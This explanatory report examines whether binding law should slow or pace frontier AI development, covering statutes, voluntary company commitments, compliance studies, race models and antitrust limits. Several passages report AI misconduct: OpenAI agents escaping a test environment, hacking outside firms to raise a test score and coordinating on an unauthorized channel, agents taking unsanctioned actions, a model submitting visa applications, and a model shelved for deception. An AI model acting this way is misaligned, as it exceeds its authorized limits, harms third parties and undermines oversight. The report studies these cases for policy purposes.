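# Binding national and regional law as a way to slow or steer AI development

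## What hard law is and what it means to slow AI development

Hard law consists of legally binding rules that a court or public authority can enforce. Soft law consists of commitments, codes and standards that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. The companies that build the most capable AI models are now subject to both, and since the summer of 2026 much of the debate over AI policy has been about whether hard law should also slow the improvement of those models. Some of the people who run these companies want governments to help slow it.

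The argument is about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. The pace of development is how fast the most advanced models become more capable, which can differ a good deal from how fast new products reach users. Pacing means deliberately controlling when developers build AI above a given capability level, without necessarily halting work.

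### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule needs a legal duty, an authority that checks whether people meet it, and a penalty if they do not. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has all three. A company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, checks compliance and can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

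Companies' promises to pause, unlike laws, are voluntary. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build bigger models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta published similar pledges in 2025. Such pledges usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's written plan for finding and reducing severe risks from its models. In August 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of the three companies, quoting their pledges and telling them to pause. The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Under the pledges, no authority could order a pause or fine a company for refusing one, so Sanders could only warn that the Senate would act if the companies did not.

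Legislators can make a promise of this kind binding. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A jurisdiction can also have some of these ingredients without the others. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines each provision in the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every public body responsible for evaluating models lacked the power to act on its findings.

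### Who makes AI law

In the United States, states have passed the main statutes on frontier AI safety. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a reference for AI company staff that covers California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. A state statute can affect conduct well outside the state, because developers rarely build a separate model for each market. Congress can override state statutes by passing a federal law that displaces them, which is called preemption.

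National law covers a whole country and can use powers that state governments lack, such as control over exports. The EU makes regional law. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own version.

What any of these legislatures can regulate depends on where the developers are. Schwab and colleagues note that a jurisdiction without a frontier developer must govern models built elsewhere, by companies it "cannot license or tax". Its main lever is control over access to its market. The US federal government, the Chinese government and the American states where developers operate can also regulate how the models are built.

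### How a frontier model comes about, and where law can attach

Developing a frontier model starts with research, in which staff try out algorithms, prepare data and run small experiments to learn what will work at scale. During training, a large cluster of chips adjusts the model's numerical parameters over a vast body of data, and further training on graded tasks improves particular skills. The company then tests the model and uses it internally for its own coding and experiments. Finally, the company releases the model through an app, through a paid interface for other companies' software, or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference.

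These stages form a loop, since a model in internal use helps with the research for its successor. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by thezvi, observed that no law explicitly prohibited a company from letting such a loop run indefinitely.

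A rule can apply at any stage of the loop. The table gives one example for each. The examples for research and internal use come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft proposals for American regulation.

| Stage | A rule that could attach there | Likely effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Minimum shares of computing power for serving outside customers (say 70 percent) and for published safety research (say 25 percent) | Large, because little computing power remains for building stronger models |
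| Training | Duties for any model above a set amount of training computation | Small for a duty to report, large if officials can withhold permission |
| Internal use | A bar on using a model for AI research until nine months after its training | Largest when AI already does much of the research |
| Release | Safety tests or official approval before launch | None directly, since training can continue |

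The training row describes a compute threshold. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number used in training measures how much computing went into a model. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold only determines which developers have legal duties, so its effect on pace depends on what those duties are. The AI Futures Project also describes a rule that would cover all the stages at once. Outside assessors would estimate the risk a company's work creates, and the government would set a maximum for that risk.

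A rule on release does not directly slow development, because a company that may not yet sell a model can still use it in-house and train the next one with its help. Hammond expected that if the interval between new models shrank to about a day, companies would keep most of them private by default. Delaying release may slow development indirectly, because sales help to pay for chips and records of customers' use can serve as training data, but companies can still use each model to build the next. Schwab and colleagues likewise conclude that duties on development and duties on deployment cannot straightforwardly replace each other. In the twenty jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions addressed the uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as their capabilities, so enforcement has to wait for harm.

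### Slowing products, slowing capabilities, pausing and banning

People who talk about "slowing AI" may have any of four aims in mind. One is to slow products, so that new models reach the public later or under more conditions. This gives hospitals, schools and security teams time to prepare, even if laboratories keep developing models at the same pace.

Advocates of pacing want to slow the growth of AI capabilities. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, whose legislative proposals are part of the case for legal speed limits, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed a July appeal for pacing, said that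 he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still allow progress much faster than today's. They hope to prevent a further, much steeper acceleration.

A pause stops AI development above some threshold for a time. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No government imposed the moratorium. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense at the time because nobody could say what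 to do with the extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. He now believes that an extra year or two spent studying models that do misbehave could greatly reduce the risk.

A ban prohibits a class of AI systems indefinitely. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

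The same legal device can serve different aims, which is one reason for the confusion. For example, requiring a minimum share of computing power to go to outside customers would slow development if the share were 70 percent. The AI Futures Project notes that a 100 percent share would amount to a pause, because no computing power would remain for frontier training. Either requirement would give customers more service from existing models, so a law that slowed the growth of capabilities could speed up the spread of products.

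### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had left a closed test environment and reached the open internet. The agents broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted by two staff members and a contractor, reported that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that nobody had authorized. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training.

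The direct damage was small, but Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He gave no calculation for this forecast. The incident was not isolated. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people across ten evaluation runs. All of these cases arose during testing, which a rule on release does not cover.

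*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the appeal that Ball had signed, appeared a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In it, employees of the leading AI companies warned that automating AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. An early version of the page listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324 a few days later. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked Washington to support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let governments moderate the speed of automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down later, and the text contains no draft law. A week after the appeal, the AI Futures Project went further and argued that Washington could already, with little preparation, require American companies to pace their work.

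The signatories turned to government because competition puts every company and every country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all parties would be safer if they all held back but each one loses by holding back alone. If that description is right, hard law can assure companies that their rivals face the same limit, which no single company can do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagreed with it. He thought the danger had grown so large that it would be rational for a company to stop by itself, and that its stopping would make it easier for others to follow.

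Until November 5, information about how fast the models were improving came largely from the companies themselves. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that score had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

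Other defensible analyses of the data put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. This range matters for lawmaking, which is slow in any case. A bill that takes two years to pass would span what used to be almost six years of progress if the figure is 2.9, but little has changed if it is 1.1. METR was more confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI's own help with the research, though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

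METR did this work at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic kept the right to redact. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could speed up other developers. METR also examined a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A public authority charged with limiting the pace of development would need a legal right to this kind of data.

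### Four positions

People who have read the same evidence still disagree about what the law should do with it, and most of them hold one of these positions:

- Governments should rely on the companies' voluntary commitments, which developers can revise as quickly as the technology changes.
- The law should require safety measures, such as testing, incident reporting and outside evaluation, and leave the speed of development to the companies.
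- The law should limit the speed of development itself, so that safety research and public institutions have time to keep up.
- The law should not slow AI, because delay would cost too much in lost benefits and in ground lost to China.

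## The case for voluntary commitments, and how they have been kept

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that little is known about how to govern frontier AI. Companies can agree on a commitment in weeks and change it if it turns out to be wrong, while a legislature that enacts a bad rule may need years to repeal it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant made this argument in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He added that several approaches can operate at the same time, and that companies in different countries can adopt the same standard without waiting for a treaty. Marchant acknowledged that soft law is hard to enforce, that its wording is often vague, and that a company can sign up mainly to look responsible. He still expected AI governance to rely heavily on it, because legislation lags so far behind the technology. Two years later, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and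 Marchant counted 634 soft-law programs for AI, dating from 2001 to 2019, and found that fewer than a third publicly described any means of enforcement.

During the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford gave a fuller version of the case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He argued that lawmakers need evidence that a safety practice works before they impose it on everyone. As a warning, he cited the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects. His model was aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and these later became the basis of federal rules. In the same way, an AI company might start with an internal policy, other companies might copy it, and legislators could make it compulsory once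 they had seen it work.

Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, a group of companies promised governments in 2024 that they would each write one, and California's SB 53 then made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. This sequence supports Wildeford's account of how soft law becomes binding. It also means that, after two years of voluntary frameworks, California's legislators did not think they were enough.

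Courts can also turn voluntary safety practices into legal obligations. A person who sues a company for negligence must show that it failed to take reasonable care, and judges often decide what is reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. Once a safety practice is common in an industry, a company that skips it is easier to sue, even if that company never promised anything. Wildeford takes this point from a study of tort law by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. A careless industry could set itself a low standard, though American judges can demand more than common practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios at a time when few tugs carried them. But a company cannot know in advance when a court will demand more, and a negligence suit normally has to wait until someone has been harmed.

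### The race to the top

Dario Amodei thinks competition can spread good practice, because once one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, its rivals adopt it to compete for the same employees, customers and press coverage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic.

Amodei's main example is recruiting. Many of the people Anthropic hires choose it because of a practice it is known for. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This pressure is plausible because talented researchers are scarce. However, the evidence is Amodei's own recollection, and he does not name the practices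 or the companies that copied them. Safety frameworks did spread across the industry after Anthropic published its own, but governments were asking for them at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much competition for staff contributed.

Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence over its rivals, staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. That drawback has grown with the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. The mechanism should also work best for practices that recruits like and that barely slow a company down, such as publishing safety research. Amodei does not claim that it can control the pace of development by itself, and most of the same essay is an outline for legislation.

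### What companies have promised governments

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records. The companies made eight promises:

- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangerous faults
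- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to copy a model
- to reward people who report vulnerabilities
- to help users recognize AI-generated sound and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- to study risks to society
- to apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

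None of these promises limited how fast a company could develop more capable models. They were also presented as an interim step before legislation. According to the summary in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration was preparing an executive order and meant to pursue a bipartisan law. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump rescinded the executive order in 2025, and Congress passed no such law.

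The British and South Korean governments obtained a stronger promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. No national law could have covered the same group. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This promise could directly slow development, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it. Wildeford counted new or updated frameworks and progress reports from seven companies around the time of the Paris summit.

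The Trump administration added a voluntary review of new models before release. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21, 2026, but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had concerns. The order he signed on June 2 was weaker. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft allowed up to 90 days for the review and the final version allowed 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

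Under the order, officials use classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing. A company can decline the review, and one that accepts can keep training its next model in the meantime.

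How well the review works is hard to judge because the government has kept its rules secret. Agencies had 60 days to write them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). They met the August 1 deadline, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) found that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using them. The rules were still unpublished in October. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether a company that takes part may also share its models with foreign governments. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A voluntary review can work like a license if companies fear the consequences of refusing, but then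 they face the pressure of binding law without published rules or a right of appeal.

The most recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to check them again. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

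The Accord supports the claim that soft law is quick. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure in July, then took another nine weeks to agree on any dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it has assessed a model.

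Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Officials have still applied some pressure. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the White House task force overseeing the Accord took its first action after a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. In October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

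The signatories and the government disagree about whether the Accord is a step toward law or a replacement for it. The text leaves room for later legislation. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same. Sacks treated the matter as settled, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety. His opposition is a weak point in Wildeford's comparison with aviation, because voluntary practice can give politicians a reason not to pass a statute as well as prepare the way for one.

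### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Enough time has passed since the 2023 commitments to measure how well companies have kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. They then looked for evidence published by each of the 16 companies by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed in about 76 percent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

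The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff, which may explain some of the gap. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies.

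Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This is a serious gap because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The second-weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, at 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

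These figures measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. Some scores are therefore probably too low, but others are too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent for labeling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no such models and mostly received full marks anyway. Meta got credit for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

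The study also cannot establish that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed next averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, a company may have scored high because it promised what it already planned to do. Testing this would require comparing each company's conduct before and after it signed, but nobody had collected the earlier data. The scores do show that outsiders could not confirm nearly half of what the companies had agreed to, after two years of public promises that no one was assigned to check.

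### Promises missed and rewritten

In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would report on all significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that the documentation would come with the full one. The dispute was over what counted as a "release", which a statute or regulator would normally define. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework for the Paris summit and said it would finish the document within three months, but it missed that deadline and published the final version in August 2025. Both companies did eventually publish. The delays show that companies can miss voluntary deadlines without a penalty, but not that the promises had no effect.

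A promise about resources is harder for outsiders to check because they would need the company's internal records. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received anything close to that share. By then, OpenAI had dissolved the team.

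Companies have also rewritten their promises openly. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It dropped the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and a more complex geopolitical situation. Wildeford allows that this may have been the right decision, and supporters of soft law count the freedom to change course among its advantages. But a company can use that freedom either to correct a mistake or to escape a promise that has become expensive, and outsiders often cannot tell which it has done.

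The most important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy containing its 2023 pledge to pause with one that no longer made the promise unconditionally. *Time* reported that under the new policy, the company would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

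These revisions are stronger evidence against voluntary pacing than late paperwork. A pledge to pause is useful only when stopping would hurt the company, which is also when the company has the most reason to rewrite it. Anthropic changed its pledge publicly and gave its reasons, so nobody can fairly accuse it of secretly breaking its word. But a government that had relied on the 2023 version would have lost its safeguard without any say.

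Even a company with good written procedures may not follow them under pressure. *The New York Times* reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal security warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's account of that report, emails show that executives pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had the highest score in the study by Wang and colleagues, but one of the five indicators it missed was giving its trust and safety team enough resources or authority.

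### Companies that held back

In late 2026, the two companies with the strongest models both showed voluntary restraint. On September 28, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

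OpenAI gave up a flagship launch because of its own tests, though no law required it to. This is evidence that internal standards can override a release schedule, but weaker evidence that they slow development. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only several weeks longer for a new flagship. The decision did not prevent the company from training models or using them internally during that time.

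Anthropic's actions came closer to pacing. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No particular incident prompted the delay, and smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. That is much shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's draft rule on internal use.

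The delay is a counterexample to the claim that competition prevents a leading company from slowing down alone. Anthropic delayed training nine months after weakening its formal pledge to pause, which suggests that a company's written promises are a poor guide to its behavior, whether those promises are strong or weak. But outsiders do not know how firm the original training schedule was. The delay may also gain little time, since the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days. And Anthropic can end any of these measures whenever it chooses. If the race to the top works for pacing as Amodei says it does for other practices, rival companies should begin to adopt similar delays during 2027 without a law requiring them.

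## The case for binding safety requirements

Shortly after Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, the policy researcher Akash Wasil predicted that competition would undermine such policies. In *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (Wasil, 2023), he imagined a Company A that needs two years to learn how to control its newest system but fears that Company B is only two months behind. He argued that Company A would feel pressure to break its own policy and build the next model anyway. Binding requirements are meant to relieve this kind of pressure, which Anthropic cited when it weakened its pledge in 2026.

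### A two-company example

In a hypothetical example, two companies each decide whether to work carefully or to race. Careful work includes tests and safeguards that delay the next model. The table shows each company's profit in arbitrary units.

| | Company B is careful | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| **Company A races** | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

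If company B is careful, company A earns 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. Racing therefore earns A one extra unit whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both companies race and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both were careful.

Suppose a law sets a fine F for racing, and the regulator has probability p of catching a company that races. The expected fine for racing is then pF. Against a careful rival, a company expects 4 − pF from racing and 3 from care. Against a racing rival, it expects 2 − pF from racing and 1 from care. If pF is greater than 1, care is the better choice in both cases, so both companies work carefully, earn 3 each and never pay the fine. This is why a company might sincerely ask for a law that restricts its own work.

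Detection matters as much as the size of the fine. To deter violations, a regulator who catches every offender needs a fine just over what the offender gains by breaking the rule, but one who catches a tenth of them needs a fine more than ten times that gain.

Many fines would be too small to deter companies. Consider a company that takes in $17 billion a quarter, or $68 billion a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) gives a similar annual rate for Anthropic in August, $65 billion. The company would earn back a flat fine of $1 million in about eight minutes. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue. If skipping a safety test brought in an extra $500 million in profit, the flat fine would not deter the company even if it was certain to be caught. The 3 percent fine would deter it if the chance of getting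 caught was above roughly 25 percent. Neither fine would deter a company that expected to gain more than $2 billion by racing.

### Where the example fails

The example assumes that each company chooses only once, that the regulator can tell racing from careful work, and that both companies are subject to the same law. If B is outside the regulator's reach and races, a careful A earns only 1.

Real companies make this choice repeatedly and can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms race when this risk is low, but when it is high they slow down out of self-interest, even without government intervention.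 At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and two evenly matched firms would see their profits grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, but by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk counts as high when racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk above 5 percent a year. Joint restraint is then worth more to both firms, because the risk outweighs the growth they give up. Nobody has measured the real values, so the model cannot show whether today's companies need a law. It does suggest that in the middle range, a law could help just by convincing each firm that the other will hold back.

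The payoffs may also be wrong. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two unsafe players earned 2 each per round and two safe players earned only 1 each. Two safe players did better overall only when the risk of losing everything could build up to more than about 13 percent. If companies face similar payoffs and think the risk is lower than that, they have no shared interest in a safety law. The case for a law must then rest on the harm to everyone else, which the payoffs in the game and the table leave out.

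### What a law adds to a promise

A statute also applies to companies that never promised anything, including those founded after it passes. If a new chief executive drops a company's policy, the company must still follow the law unless the legislature repeals it.

Legal force also changes what outside inspectors can achieve. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to the company. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An AI company can ignore the advice of evaluators it invited, or stop inviting them. Amodei's proposal partly answers this objection, since he also called on governments to require other frontier companies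 to host evaluators.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that want to slow AI development together may need a law that allows it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Judges weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily rule an agreement to limit output illegal without considering the reasons for it.

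In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could see an agreed pause as a limit on output. To make a pause credible, companies would have to commit to it, verify each other's compliance and punish cheating, but these steps would help prove that they had an agreement. A safety defense might also fail. The Supreme Court rejected one in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about a catastrophic risk to people who are not parties to any transaction. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of years in court and triple damages.

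Lawyers for four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly backed Amodei's call for pacing, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Nor do they object to the companies seeking regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The claim may be weak, since several executives praising an essay on the same day is not obviously an agreement, but it shows that companies can be sued before they have signed anything.

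Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for one. Companies later sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers' incentives do not lead them to prevent the risks.

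Much safety work probably needs no special permission. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, shared incident reports and pooled computing power for safety research, none of which requires companies to sell less. The legal risk is greatest when companies agree to slow down. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring. A statute that required only testing and reporting would not remove the legal risk of agreeing to slow down.

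### Disclosure and incident reporting

Legislators have five main tools for making developers more careful: disclosure, incident reporting, mandatory testing and audit, approval before release, and liability. Anthropic (2026) combined versions of the first four in its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal to governments published in June. The framework would leave existing liability law in place. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It addresses risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

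In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with the framework, Amodei explained why Anthropic had previously asked only for disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models posed real risks to cybersecurity.

Disclosure is the weakest tool because a company can publish alarming results and carry on. It delays a release only until the required documents are ready. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company would publish a safety framework, test results for each significantly more capable model it released, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. These reports would also cover models used internally if they were substantially riskier than the public ones.

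Disclosure may still affect the pace of development indirectly. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Requiring companies to reveal those capabilities would shrink that lead. A report every six months may be too infrequent to do this, and Anthropic says companies may need to report more often if progress accelerates.

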